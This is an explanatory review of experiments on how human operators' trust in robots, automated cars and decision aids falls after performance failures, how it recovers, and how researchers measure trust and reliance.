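# How human trust in an autonomous system falls after performance degradation, and how that trust can be signalled back to the system

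## What trust and reliance mean when a person supervises a machine

Research on trust in automation concerns people who hand part of a task to a machine and remain responsible for the result. The machine may be a controller in a process plant, a driving system, a mobile robot or a group of robots. Since the late 1980s, experimenters have studied what happens to an operator's trust when the machine starts to perform badly. Trust usually falls, and the operator then watches the machine more closely, corrects it or takes over. In more recent work, researchers try to signal this loss of trust to the machine in a form it can act on.

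*Potential Measures for Detecting Trust Changes* (Kaniarasu, Steinfeld and colleagues, 2012) analyses data from an experiment in which a person had to bring a real robot through a slalom course. The robot had an autonomous mode, in which it steered itself, and a shared mode, in which the person took part in the steering. At places on the course fixed beforehand, the experimenters lowered the robot's reliability (the share of occasions on which it performs its task correctly), so that it began to miss turns. After each miss, an audio message gave the number of wrong turns so far and the penalty for them. The operator, who was short of time and had a second task to do, had to decide whether to let the robot keep steering itself.

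When a person sets goals for a machine, monitors its work and intervenes when needed, engineers call the arrangement supervisory control. *Modeling Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Rezaei Khavas, Ahmadzadeh and Robinette, 2020) describes it as a relation between a supervisor and a worker. On the slalom course, the operator delegates by choosing the autonomous mode, oversees by watching the robot and listening for warnings, and intervenes by switching modes. A pilot using an autopilot and a person in charge of several unmanned vehicles are in much the same position. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes these cases from teams in which people and machines have distinct roles and depend on one another's work, because experiments have found that the two arrangements differ.

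### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

*Trust in automation*, a review of the field by Lee and See (2004), gives the most widely used definition of trust. It defines trust as a person's attitude that an agent will help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Here the agent is the robot, and the operator's goals are to finish in time and with few penalties. The outcome is uncertain because the operator cannot know whether the robot will make the next turn, and the operator is vulnerable because a missed turn sets back those goals. Kohn and colleagues note that if either uncertainty or risk is missing, certainty and control take the place of trust, so an operator who could predict every turn would not need to trust the robot.

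Mayer, Davis and Schoorman defined trust as an intention, the willingness to be vulnerable to another party, in a 1995 model of trust inside organisations that many automation researchers have borrowed. Some writers use the word for the risky act itself. Lee and See sort out the disagreement with a framework from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow.

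On the slalom course, an operator who sees two misses in a row and hears the warnings might come to believe that the robot is now unreliable. That belief would produce a wary attitude, which is partly a feeling and not just an estimate. The operator would then intend to take over before the next gate, but whether they do so would depend on the time left and on the second task.

In this scheme, trust is the operator's attitude, and reliance is the behaviour of leaving the task to the system instead of intervening or working manually. Reliance can be partial, as in the shared mode. Lee and See separate trust from reliance because workload and self-confidence also change what operators do. A researcher who defines trust as behaviour will count the effects of those two factors as effects of trust.

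Trustworthiness, by contrast, belongs to the machine. It is how far the system deserves trust for a given task, and Lee and See equate it with the automation's capability. Operators can't observe it directly. They form beliefs about the machine's performance (what it does and has done), its process (how its algorithms work) and its purpose (why it was built), and any of these can be wrong. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed people videos of a robot arm whose task was to put a disposable water bottle into a trash can. In one video the arm threw away a reusable thermos instead, and 42% of the participants took this for a success. The robot had failed, but those participants had seen no reason to trust it less. Calibration, which is how well trust matches capability, is covered in its own section.

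A person can rely on a machine without trusting it. Suppose the slalom operator no longer trusts the robot but is too busy to steer. The operator leaves the robot in control, and anyone watching only the controls would conclude that the operator was satisfied. Kaniarasu and colleagues found what looks like the same pattern. Participants who had accumulated more warnings before they switched modes reported lower trust (a correlation of −0.40) but spent more of the run in full autonomy (0.42).

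The data are not enough to decide between two explanations. Workload seems the more obvious one, since the experimenters deliberately made the task too demanding to finish without the autonomous mode. Kaniarasu and colleagues instead suggest that people who face a system that keeps failing cannot tell its errors from their own, and settle for whichever way of controlling it is easier. The data are also limited, because the correlations cover only participants who switched in response to a warning, and at most 39 of the 400 recorded switches were responses to a warning.

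Conversely, an operator may trust the robot and still steer by hand. Lee and See give several reasons for this. Engaging the automation may take more effort than it saves, or more time than the operator has. Some people also take control to find out how a system behaves, even though they know performance will suffer. Self-confidence matters a great deal too, because operators weigh their trust in the machine against their confidence in doing the job themselves. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment by Liu, Fuld and Wickens, in which people had more confidence in themselves than in an automated system that was modelled on their own behaviour and performed exactly as well as they did. Manual control is therefore weak evidence of distrust, since it may only mean that operators trust the machine somewhat less than themselves.

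The available evidence suggests that such cases are common enough to matter. In *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed studies that had measured both trust and dependence, their word for reliance. The average correlation across people was quite low, so those who trusted automation more did not necessarily depend on it more. The relationship was somewhat more orderly in experiments that varied the automation's reliability. Higher reliability increased both trust and dependence, but trust ratings rose twice as fast.

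Individual studies vary widely around that average. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (2024) cites one experiment that found a strong link between self-reported trust and behaviour, and others in which the two differed so clearly that one team coined the phrase "trust reliance paradox". *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* (2023) describes the relation as generally positive but highly variable in strength. A fall in trust therefore probably makes a person more likely to intervene, but neither can be reliably inferred from the other.

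### Forms of degradation

Performance degradation can mean anything from one missed turn to a lasting fall in reliability, and researchers often use "failure" for quite different things in their experiments.

The simplest form of performance degradation is a single failure. Violette and colleagues classify single failures using a scheme that the psychologist James Reason devised for human error. In a slip, the plan is right but the execution goes wrong, as when a robot's gripper does not open and its arm pushes a bottle along the table. In a lapse, the robot loses the plan partway, as when it moves towards the bottle and freezes. In a mistake, the robot fluently carries out a wrong plan, such as putting a stapler in the trash. Robinette and Wagner (2015), in *The Effect of Robot Performance on Human-Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, found a significant loss of trust after a robot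 failed once in a navigation task. Because failures also recur, Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026) set out to study sequences of them in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*.

A period of low reliability is harder for the operator to recognise. Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012) placed such periods at different points in a run in *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, the source of the slalom data. The operator can't observe the robot's error rate directly and has to infer a change in it from several events. A single wrong turn is compatible with a robot that makes 95% of its turns correctly and with one that makes only half of them correctly. The period may end before the operator has seen enough turns to be confident that reliability has dropped.

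Lee and See call a failure acute if the automation later regains its earlier capability, as after a repair, and chronic if the loss is permanent, as with a software bug. A chronic fault may leave most of the system's function intact. For example, a pump controller might always deliver slightly less than the set flow, and an operator who understood the fault could set the flow higher. The fault would remain, but the controller would be more predictable to that operator, who could reasonably rely on it.

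Some robots in a group can fail while the rest carry on, so an operator may trust some robots and not others, or judge the group as a whole. Kohn and colleagues note that people may regard automation either as a set of components or as one collective. When the components are separate, the loss of trust can be limited to the faulty one. Lee and See review two process-control studies, from 1992 and 1996, in which a fault in one automatic controller did not lower trust in similar controllers that worked independently of it. In a swarm, however, an operator has some reason to let distrust of a few robots spread to the whole, because the robots coordinate through local exchanges with their neighbours, without a central controller, and a faulty robot can affect healthy ones.

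### How researchers measure trust

Trust is an attitude, so nobody can observe it directly. Researchers ask people about their trust or infer it from their behaviour, and some also take bodily measurements. Each method measures a different stage between belief and behaviour.

Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire after the run. In the slalom experiment, participants filled in an established trust scale after each run. Such scales are easy to administer and allow comparison between studies, but they reduce a whole run to one score. A robot that failed badly for two minutes and then recovered could get the same rating as one that was mediocre throughout. Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013) made this objection in *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust*. They added that ratings given afterwards are open to primacy and recency effects, in which people's memories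 give extra weight to the start and end of an experience.

There is good evidence that people give extra weight to a robot's most recent performance. Luebbers, Tabrez and colleagues (2024), in *Recency Bias in Task Performance History Affects Perceptions of Robot Competence*, showed 53 people six videos of a robot arm delivering furniture parts. Everyone saw the same two successes, two partial successes and two failures, but in one of three orders. The competence ratings participants gave between videos averaged about the same in every order, but their trust at the end was 2.59 on a seven-point scale when the failures came last, compared with 3.68 when they came first and 3.65 when they came in the middle.

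If the start carried extra weight, as the other half of the claim holds, early failures should have produced lower ratings than failures in the middle. The last two numbers show that they did not. With about 18 people in each group, the study could have missed a small effect. Its participants also watched videos and had nothing to supervise, so primacy remains possible in longer runs with real control.

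Trust questionnaires also have problems. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* (2026) points out that many mix items about trust as an attitude with items about trust as an intention. When Desai and colleagues ran a regression on their 2012 data, they found that participants' trust depended more on their own actions than on the robot's performance, so a low score may partly reflect how operators felt about their own driving.

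Collecting repeated ratings during the run avoids relying on people's memory of how much they trusted the robot. In *Anytime Trust Rating Dynamics in a Human-Robot Interaction Task* (2024), people directed a remote robot arm that sorted cargo aboard a simulated space station. The robot's performance changed from trial to trial, and people could move a trust slider beside the video at any time. If the slider doesn't move, trust may have stayed the same, or the operator may have been too busy to touch it, which is most likely when the robot is failing. Prompting for ratings at fixed intervals removes this ambiguity but interrupts the work. Kaniarasu and colleagues looked for other measures partly because surveys disrupt the operation being studied.

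Trust can be measured by having people bet money on a robot. Violette and colleagues gave each of their 326 participants $10. Before each of three videos, participants bet $2 on either the robot or a fair coin. They also rated their confidence in each choice from 1 to 5. The score is that rating, positive for a bet on the robot and negative for a bet on the coin, so it runs from −5 to 5 with no zero. Betting on the robot implies that the participant believes it will succeed at least half the time.

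Violette and colleagues rightly call the result perceived reliability rather than trust, because it captures the belief at the start of the chain and little of what follows. They also describe the measure as strictly objective, which seems too generous because, although the choice costs money, the size of the score comes from an ordinary self-report. The coin also sets a low threshold. Someone who thought the robot would succeed six times in ten should bet on it, but might still be unwilling to leave it unattended near anything fragile.

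An experimenter can measure reliance without questioning or interrupting the operator, by logging in real time how long he stays in autonomous mode and when he leaves it. But the log records only behaviour, so the busy operator described earlier would look like a trusting one. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* notes that a person may decide to rely on a system whether or not he thinks it highly trustworthy. Takeovers are also hard to interpret. In the slalom data, about nine in ten mode switches were not responses to a warning, and many of these were switches back into autonomy, so a switch alone is weak evidence that trust has just dropped.

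*From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* (2025), a review of thirty years of this research, recommends that researchers pair self-report with measures of behaviour. Using both is most useful when they disagree. If an operator's trust ratings fall but the operator keeps the robot in autonomous mode, the experimenter has a reason to look at workload that would not be apparent from either measure alone.

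## How trust falls and returns over time when reliability drops

In experiments that collect repeated ratings, trust usually drops as soon as the operator notices a failure, then climbs back over several more ratings if the machine works properly again. The evidence comes mainly from process control and driving, with some support from experiments on remotely operated robots. There are exceptions, such as an experiment in which average trust hardly changed as the reliability of a decision aid fell in steps from 100% to 50%.

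### Faults in a simulated pasteurization plant

Lee and Moray published the best-known record of how trust falls and returns in 1992. Their participants ran a simulated orange juice pasteurization plant, with two pumps and a heater that could each work automatically or under manual control. Yang, Schemanske and Searle report in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) that each participant completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, and rated trust on a ten-point scale after each trial.

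Trust rose a little while the pump worked and fell sharply after trials 26 and 40, which is when Yang and colleagues say the pump had faults. Dekarske, Kong and Joshi (2024), in *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy*, write instead that a pump failed for a single trial on one day and on every trial of another day. Both accounts could be right if the fault at trial 40 was the first of a lasting series. Lee (1992) does distinguish transient from continuous faults in his dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, which used the same kind of simulated plant.

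Lee and Moray first fitted an ordinary regression, which traced changes in trust to the occurrence of a fault and to the plant's performance. A regression of that kind treats each trial separately. They therefore used time-series analysis to build what they called a trust transfer function, which *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* prints as follows:

T(t) = φ₁T(t−1) + A₁P(t) + A₁φ₂P(t−1) + A₂F(t) + A₂φ₃F(t−1) + a(t)

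- T(t) is trust after trial t, and φ₁ sets how much of the previous trial's trust carries over.
- P is the plant's performance, measured as total output divided by total input, and A₁ is its weight.
- F is the fault and A₂ is its weight, which has to be negative if faults lower trust.
- φ₂ and φ₃ adjust the influence of the previous trial's performance and fault, and a(t) is random noise.

The carry-over term gives trust inertia, so it moves gradually toward the level that the machine's current performance would justify. As an illustration with made-up values, suppose that φ₁ is 0.6, a fault lowers trust by 2 points in the trial where it occurs, and φ₃ is zero. This example leaves out the further loss of trust that comes through poorer performance. If the pump fails for one trial and then works perfectly, trust is 2 points below its usual level after the failed trial, 1.2 points below after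 the next trial and 0.7 points below after the one after that. If the pump keeps failing, the loss grows from 2 points to 3.2 and then 3.9, and levels off at 5.

A trust rating taken straight after the first fault would be the same whether the fault was passing or permanent. An experimenter who stopped there would overstate the lasting damage from a passing fault and understate the damage from a permanent one. In the real ratings reported in Lee's dissertation, both transient and continuous faults also affected trust over several trials.

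The equation goes back only one trial. Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, a US Air Force report that adapted the model to pilots, explain that adding values from two or three trials back did not improve the fit. They infer that people in that experiment used no more than one previous trial. This result is easy to overinterpret, because the previous trial's trust already includes whatever remains of the effect of every earlier fault. Someone whose trust followed the equation could carry the effect of a failure for many trials without remembering the failure.

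In a later experiment, Yang and colleagues also found that a decision aid's failures changed trust more than its successes did. They gave 75 people 40 trials of a picture-recognition task with an aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. After each trial, participants learned whether their final answer was correct and rated their trust. Yang and colleagues describe a similar result from a 2012 experiment by Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, in which trust declined sharply after one or two failures among about 20 successes.

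Lee and Moray's equation can account for part of this asymmetry because it has a separate term for faults. But its coefficients are fixed, so lost trust always returns at the same rate. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025) proposes a model that switches between several linear equations, which lets trust respond differently to good and bad performance. The model's coefficients also vary between supervisors, so two people can lose different amounts of trust after the same failure.

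There are reasons to be careful with the original equation. The 2023 review objects that nothing in the model explains why trust should be a linear combination of these terms, and that the model relies on particular measures of performance and faults, which tie it to the experiment it came from. Dekarske and colleagues point to the rating instructions, which asked participants to assess "the plant's performance" by its predictability and dependability, their faith in it and their trust in it. This wording may well have made the ratings follow performance more closely than they otherwise would have.

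Dekarske and colleagues' own experiment gives some independent support to the idea that trust carries over. In it, 80 people searched a grid for odd-looking circles alongside a software agent that reported 20%, 50% or 100% of the circles it found. Participants rated their trust after each of 63 trials. In the group where the agent's capability changed from trial to trial, a time-series model performed better, and overall the gain in predicting the next rating was moderate. Past trust therefore seems to help predict later trust in a quite different task, though by less than the pasteurization results might suggest.

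Lee's dissertation also examined how operators' behavior changed with their trust. In the second experiment, a time-series model of trust and self-confidence, combined with individual biases, explained 60.9% to 86.5% of the variance in how much operators used the three automatic controllers. In the fourth experiment, operators more often monitored the automation they distrusted. Muir and Moray also found in 1996 that monitoring increased as trust fell.

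### Periods of low reliability in a mobile robot

The slalom experiment applied these questions to a remotely steered robot. Desai and colleagues argued in 2012 that methods from process control needed to be altered because industrial plants are highly structured, while robots often have to work in unstructured places. Periods of low reliability affected participants' trust, how often and when they switched modes, and how they assessed their own performance.

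The effect on self-assessment may explain why, in the regression, trust was more closely related to participants' own actions than to the robot's performance. An operator who sees the robot miss a turn in autonomous mode may blame himself for not taking over.

The robot's performance may still have mattered substantially, because operators act partly in response to its errors. A regression that includes both can attribute to the operators' actions an effect that began with a missed turn. Even so, Lee and Moray's equation has no term for what the operator does, and a version for the slalom course would probably need one.

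Kaniarasu and colleagues counted 125 mode switches in runs where reliability dropped early, 181 where it dropped in the middle and 94 where it dropped late. The count for late drops may be lowest partly because an operator who leaves autonomous mode near the end of a run has little time to switch back. That would not explain why early drops led to fewer switches than middle ones.

Operators may also have been slower to recognise an early drop. When participants switched after a warning, they had already received more warnings if the drop came early, and they took longer to react to the latest one. Kaniarasu and colleagues interpret this longer reaction time as slower recognition. However, the same paper cites the original analysis as showing, at least as worded, that switches away from autonomy were twice as slow with middle drops as with early ones. The two results may cover different sets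 of switches, or one may contain an error. Few switches followed a warning, so the reaction-time result is weak evidence.

In 2013 Desai and colleagues also collected ratings while the robot was moving. They found that trust had inertia, and that questionnaires given after the run missed the loss of trust caused by early drops in reliability. An operator could lose trust in the first minutes and regain most of it before filling out the questionnaire.

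According to a project report on this line of work, reproduced in the research grant database Grantome, failures had a "direct and immediate" influence on trust. This is compatible with inertia, because in the pasteurization model trust also starts to fall in the trial where the fault occurs, and the rest of the change takes time.

Desai and colleagues also tested giving the operator feedback on the robot's confidence. The feedback changed how participants divided control between themselves and the robot, independently of trust. The project report adds that status feedback can raise trust but increases the operator's workload. This workload may be one reason for the change in control, since an operator who has to read another display has less attention left for steering.

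### A swerving car on the motorway

The most detailed record of recovery comes from *How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025), a driving-simulator study of conditional automation, in which the car drives itself and the driver may do something else but has to take over when necessary. The 40 participants, who had little or no experience of automated driving, could watch YouTube on a tablet while the car drove along 33 km of motorway. During each drive of about 15 minutes, they gave a spoken trust rating from 1 to 7 eight times, and eye-tracking glasses recorded where they were looking.

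All participants first completed a low-risk drive in sunshine and then a high-risk one with heavy rain, poor visibility and money apparently at stake. Average trust fell from 5.72 in the first drive to 3.77 in the second. Manual takeovers rose from 1.32 to 3.32 per drive, and the share of time spent looking at the video fell from 42% to 27%.

Ebinger and colleagues attribute the two-point difference to risk, but some of it may be a response to performance. The high-risk drive also included four slight swerves towards the lane marking, which a driver could reasonably take as a sign that the automation was working less well. The fixed order of the drives is less of a worry, because trust tends to rise with use and ratings were lower in the second drive.

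In the third drive the car failed outright, swerving strongly into the neighbouring lane twice for about 20 seconds each time. Some drivers experienced both swerves early in the drive (at 4.3 and 9.4 km) and the others late (at 21.6 and 26.7 km). Trust fell by about a third on average after the failure. Ebinger and colleagues tracked recovery in the 20 drivers with early failures. These drivers' trust was already rising significantly ten seconds after the second swerve ended, and it kept rising over the next two ratings.

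Ebinger and colleagues conclude that trust recovered fully. Judging by the drive's average speed, the early-failure group had a little over ten minutes of trouble-free driving after the second swerve, so recovery took minutes. With only 20 drivers, the study could have missed a small loss of trust that lasted to the end of the drive.

They suggest that an unexpected failure contradicts the driver's mental model, or understanding of what the system does and why. The driver notices the contradiction at once but needs time to see that the car is working again and to fit the failure into that understanding. This would explain why trust falls quickly and returns more slowly. The experiment did not measure mental models, so this explanation is a conjecture. Trust would also follow a similar curve if earlier trust simply carried over.

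Drivers watched the road more after the failure and then went back to watching it less. The paper's abstract and results section both report this, but its conclusion reverses the initial change in monitoring, stating that drivers decreased "their trust and monitoring immediately". The mistake probably arose because the paper reports the percentage of time spent looking at the video, which falls when drivers watch the road more.

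With the direction corrected, the result matches what Lee and Muir and Moray found in process control. One difference is that trust took longer to return than to fall, whereas monitoring showed no such asymmetry. Some drivers may have gone back to their videos before they fully trusted the car again. Ebinger and colleagues caution that they can't tell from their data whether attitude and behaviour really diverged. Their measurements were fairly coarse because they averaged monitoring over one-minute periods, three times as long as a swerve.

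### Reliability that changes in steps

In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) studied a much less conspicuous change than a sudden swerve. Participants saw images made up of blue and orange squares in a ratio of 51 to 49 and decided which colour was more common. They answered, received a recommendation from an automated aid and then gave a final answer. Holland and colleagues analysed data from 80 participants recruited online, after excluding people who seemed not to be engaged in the task.

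The experiment had six blocks of 50 trials. For half of the participants, the aid's reliability rose by ten percentage points per block, from 50% to 100%, and for the other half it fell from 100% to 50%. Participants rated their trust every ten trials. Holland and colleagues measured dependence on the aid's advice as the share of disagreements in which a participant switched to the aid's answer.

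Average trust did not change significantly in either group, and the two groups did not differ. Dependence rose by about 0.02 per block when reliability increased and fell by about 0.03 per block when it decreased. Neither slope was significant, but the difference between them was. The accuracy of final answers followed reliability much more strongly.

Holland and colleagues conclude that dependence can change independently of trust. This is plausible given the loose relation between the two in other studies, but switching, the measure of dependence, could rise and fall with reliability even if nobody's willingness to follow the aid had changed. When the aid is always right, it disagrees only with participants who are wrong, and they have probably been guessing and will switch easily. When the aid is right half the time, it also disagrees with many participants who have answered correctly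 and may be more confident. Final accuracy would follow reliability too, as long as people took some of the advice.

The flat trust ratings may reflect a lack of feedback. Holland and colleagues suspect that participants had too little feedback to judge their own performance, and the same lack would make it hard to judge the aid. With a ratio of 51 to 49, looking at the image again would not reveal much. In a broadly similar task, Yang and colleagues told participants after every trial whether their final answer was correct, and those participants did adjust their trust. In the slalom project, operators with poorer awareness of the robot's situation trusted it more. These results suggest that trust falls in response to failures people can see, and that a large drop in reliability may not reduce trust if its effects are hard to notice.

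An earlier experiment by Rittenberg and colleagues fits this pattern less well. Over 300 trials, trust fell in both groups, including the one whose aid was improving. Holland and colleagues, who built on that experiment and used the same range of reliability, suggest that the order of events may matter, because their own participants committed to an answer before they saw the advice. Nobody appears to have tested this directly, and it does not explain why trust in an improving aid would fall.

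### Does it matter when the drop occurs?

The effect of when reliability drops seems to differ between the slalom experiments and the driving study, and between the slalom experiments themselves. According to Ebinger and colleagues' summary, late drops damaged trust more in the 2012 experiment, while early drops did more damage in the 2013 experiment. In the driving study, trust fell by 30.9% after an early failure and by 34.6% after a late one, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.63).

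The three results come from three ways of measuring loss of trust. In 2012, participants rated their trust after the run, when it had had time to recover from an early drop in reliability but not from a late one. In 2013, they reported changes in trust during the run, and Desai and colleagues added these up into a single score. Ebinger and colleagues object that this score includes the long period of low trust after an early drop but only part of that period after a late one, because the run ends. They instead compared the last rating before the failure with the first one after it.

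The illustrative values for Lee and Moray's equation show how much this could matter. In a run of 12 trials, a one-trial fault occurs at either trial 2 or trial 11. The fault lowers trust by 2 points, and the carry-over is 0.6.

| Way of measuring the loss | Fault at trial 2 | Fault at trial 11 | Study with a similar measure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Points below normal at the end of the run | 0.01 | 1.2 | Desai and colleagues, 2012 |
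| Points below normal, summed over all trials | 5.0 | 3.2 | Desai and colleagues, 2013 |
| Points lost at the fault itself | 2.0 | 2.0 | Ebinger and colleagues, 2025 |

The simulated operator reacts the same way to both faults, yet the late one looks worse on the first measure, the early one looks worse on the second, and the third shows no difference. This reproduces the pattern of all three experiments without any real effect of timing. It also fits the finding by Luebbers and colleagues that final trust was lowest when a robot's failures came last. I therefore think the choice of measure best explains the conflict over trust ratings, although a calculation with invented values cannot prove it.

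The driving study does not rule out an effect of failure timing either. It had 20 drivers in each group, and individuals differed widely. Based on the reported averages and standard deviations, the 95% interval ranges from a late failure reducing trust by about 19 percentage points more than an early one to reducing it by about 12 points less.

Differences between the tasks may still affect behaviour. Slalom operators switched modes more often after a drop in reliability in the middle of the run than after an early one, and the way trust is scored cannot explain this. Someone who has just started to drive a robot has little sense of how many turns it normally misses, and so may need to see more errors before noticing that it has become worse. An operator does not need that experience to recognise a fault when a car swerves into the next lane. If this explanation is right, timing should affect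 how soon operators respond mainly when the degradation is hard to recognise.

The effect of length of exposure is harder to judge because the "early" failure in the driving study came about two minutes into the third drive, when participants had already spent about half an hour with automated driving. Ebinger and colleagues tried to limit the effect of this experience by telling them that each drive used a different version of the system. A failure in someone's first minutes with a machine might still have a different effect.

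Renata and Lee, in *Modeling Automation Trust Diffusion in Teams*, note that studies of how individual and team trust develops typically last only hours or days. The pasteurization experiment took three days, and each participant in the driving study drove for less than an hour. These experiments are too short to show how a first failure affects the trust of an operator who has watched a machine run well for a year. The operator might lose less trust because they have seen so much good performance, or more because they have stopped expecting failures.

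## What makes a loss of trust larger or smaller

How much trust people lose after a failure depends on whether it did harm, what kind of failure it was, how many failures came before it, and what message followed it. The experiments that separate these factors mostly used decision aids and robots with short, simple tasks.

### Failures against successes

Yang and colleagues designed their picture-recognition experiment to separate the aid's performance from the participant's. In each trial, participants saw two pictures, picked the one they remembered from an earlier set, received the aid's recommendation and made a final choice. Because there were only two options, participants could tell whether the aid had been right once they learned whether their final choice was correct. The table gives the average change in trust on a scale from 0 to 100.

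| First answer | Aid's advice | Final answer | Average change in trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

In Yang and colleagues' study, a failure of the aid changed trust roughly three times as much as a success. In the fairest comparisons, where the participant's answers were the same and only the aid's advice differed, the changes were 4.2 points against 1.6, and 3.7 against 1.2. People in earlier studies had seen only one or two failures, which might have stood out because they were rare. In this study, the group whose aid was 70% reliable saw 12 failures in 40 trials. Yang and colleagues found no sign that the aid's overall reliability altered the size of the individual changes, so they pooled the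 three groups and give no separate ratio for the 70% group.

They describe the asymmetry as a negativity bias, but someone who kept a running average of the aid's record would show it too. Suppose a person believes the aid is right 75% of the time. A failure pulls that estimate towards 0%, 75 points away, and a success pulls it towards 100%, 25 points away. If each trial closes the same fraction of the gap, a failure moves the estimate three times as far as a success, which is close to the ratio in the experiment. By the same reasoning, the ratio should be nine to one for an aid believed to be 90% reliable. Yang and colleagues saw no such difference between groups, but participants in the 90% group met only four failures each, so the experiment may have been too small to detect it.

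Either way, small changes in trust add up. If the rows of the table were equally common, trust would gradually fall if the aid were right less than about 73% of the time and rise if it were right more often. After the 40 trials, average trust was 57 in the 70% group, 74 in the 80% group and 82 in the 90% group.

### Harm done, and whether the operator needed the help

When the aid gave wrong advice to participants who had first answered correctly, their trust fell by 5.0 points if they switched to the wrong answer and by 3.7 points if they kept the right one. Yang and colleagues attribute this difference to outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by its outcome. The aid made the same error in both cases, and they find it disconcerting that people partly forgave it when it did no harm.

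These results can also be read another way, because participants' own choices determined which row of the table they were in. Those who kept the right answer had probably remembered the picture well and already doubted the advice, so learning that it was wrong would have surprised them less. To isolate the effect of the outcome, an experimenter would have to randomize whether a given error did harm. When the advice was correct, the final result made no significant difference (1.9 points against 1.6).

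Correct advice raised trust more when the participant's first answer had been wrong (1.9 points) than when it had been right (1.2 points). Yang and colleagues call this a contrast effect, in which people judge the aid against their own performance. Wrong advice also seemed to lower trust more when the participant's first answer had been right (5.0 points against 4.2), although this difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.07).

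Yang and colleagues count the contrast effect as evidence that people adjust their trust irrationally. That seems harsh, because if trust is the attitude that a system will help someone reach a goal, people have more reason to trust an aid that corrects their wrong answer than one that repeats their right answer. The pattern suggests that skilled operators, who would seldom fail alone, might gain trust more slowly than beginners from the same record of successes.

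### Slips, freezes and wrong plans

In their betting experiment, published in March 2026, Violette and colleagues compared different kinds of failure. Each participant first watched one of eleven videos of the robot arm. Five showed a failure, five showed the same failures followed immediately by a success, and one showed only a success. The table gives the average change in perceived reliability, on the scale from −5 to 5, with standard errors of roughly 0.7 to 0.9.

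| What the robot did | Failure only | Failure, then success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slip: pushed the bottle along with a closed gripper | −3.40 | +0.23 |
| Lapse: froze on the way to the bottle | −2.46 | +1.60 |
| Mistake: put a marker into a mug | −1.68 | +1.13 |
| Mistake: put a stapler into the trash | −0.67 | +0.61 |
| Mistake: put a reusable thermos into the trash | +0.19 | +1.93 |

The plain success raised the score by 1.31. Slips damaged trust the most and mistakes the least, but the evidence for this is weaker than it appears from the paper's abstract. The test for a difference between the five failures gave a p-value of 0.034, which rose to 0.068 after correction for multiple tests, above the threshold of 0.05. Part of the difference between failures also comes from the thermos video, which many participants took for a success. Violette and colleagues cite earlier work in which slips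 and mistakes damaged trust equally.

If the difference is real, a plausible explanation is that a robot that drops a stapler into the trash still shows that it can pick up an object and put it where it was told to. One participant gave almost exactly this reason for still believing in the robot's abilities. The marker robot got both the object and the destination wrong, so it would give people less reason to believe in its abilities.

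This ranking is slightly worrying for someone who supervises a robot, because people who lose little trust after the robot smoothly throws away the wrong object may be underrating the more dangerous fault. A frozen arm is easy to spot and often harmless, whereas an arm that smoothly throws away the wrong object shows no outward sign of trouble and may repeat the mistake.

Some participants thought that the marker robot had disobeyed, which would make its failure a deliberate choice rather than an error. *Trust violations due to error or choice* (2025) found that an explanation after an error restored every measured aspect of trustworthiness. After a deliberate choice, an explanation restored perceived ability but not perceived benevolence or integrity. The results were the same for human and robot partners.

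Later successes did much to restore confidence, without any apology or explanation. After two more videos of the robot succeeding, 95% of all participants backed it with a confidence of at least 3 out of 5. Even those who had seen the slip ended more confident than they started. The groups that had first seen only a failure finished lower than the others, at 3.88 against 4.58. The failure may have had a lasting effect, or the difference may be due to these participants having seen one fewer success.

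Violette and colleagues conclude that a failure does not matter if the robot then completes the task. The videos that ended in success did not differ significantly from one another. But each video had only about 30 viewers, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference, such as the one between the slip that ended well (+0.23) and the plain success (+1.31).

### A second failure, and an apology

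Robots that fail once often fail again. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025), 30 students worked in a laboratory with a four-legged robot on two construction tasks. The robot fetched foam bricks for a wall in one task and counted the bricks left in the store in the other. During each task, it first succeeded and displayed a happy face. It then failed, displayed a sad face, apologised aloud and asked for a second chance.

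In the delivery task, trust on a scale from 0 to 100 fell from 76.5 to 57.0 after the failure and rose to 65.6 after the apology. In the counting task, it fell from 74.2 to 54.1 and rose to 61.8. Naderi and colleagues report that the apology repaired 44% of the loss in the delivery task and 38% in the counting task. But every participant received the apology, so nobody knows how much trust would have returned after the same pause without it.

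The individual questionnaire items are more informative than the total score. The delivery failure lowered agreement that the robot met the needs of the task from 86 to 41. After the apology, ratings of friendliness and communication returned to the high 70s, but ratings of competence and consistency rose only from the low 50s to the low 60s. It was reasonable for participants to keep much of their doubt about the robot's ability, because an apology contains no evidence that the robot will do better. Competence matters most to someone deciding whether to leave the robot alone with the job.

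Repeated failure affected what participants were willing to do more than it affected their ratings. The second failure lowered trust by about as much as the first, and average trust was only about four points lower at the end of the second task than at the end of the first. But the share of participants who would have given the robot another chance fell from 90% after one failure to 63% after two, which in a group of 30 is a fall from 27 people to 19. Those who gave up commonly said that two errors in two simple tasks showed the robot was not reliable enough. A small fall in average trust can change many decisions if a lot of people were already close to refusing.

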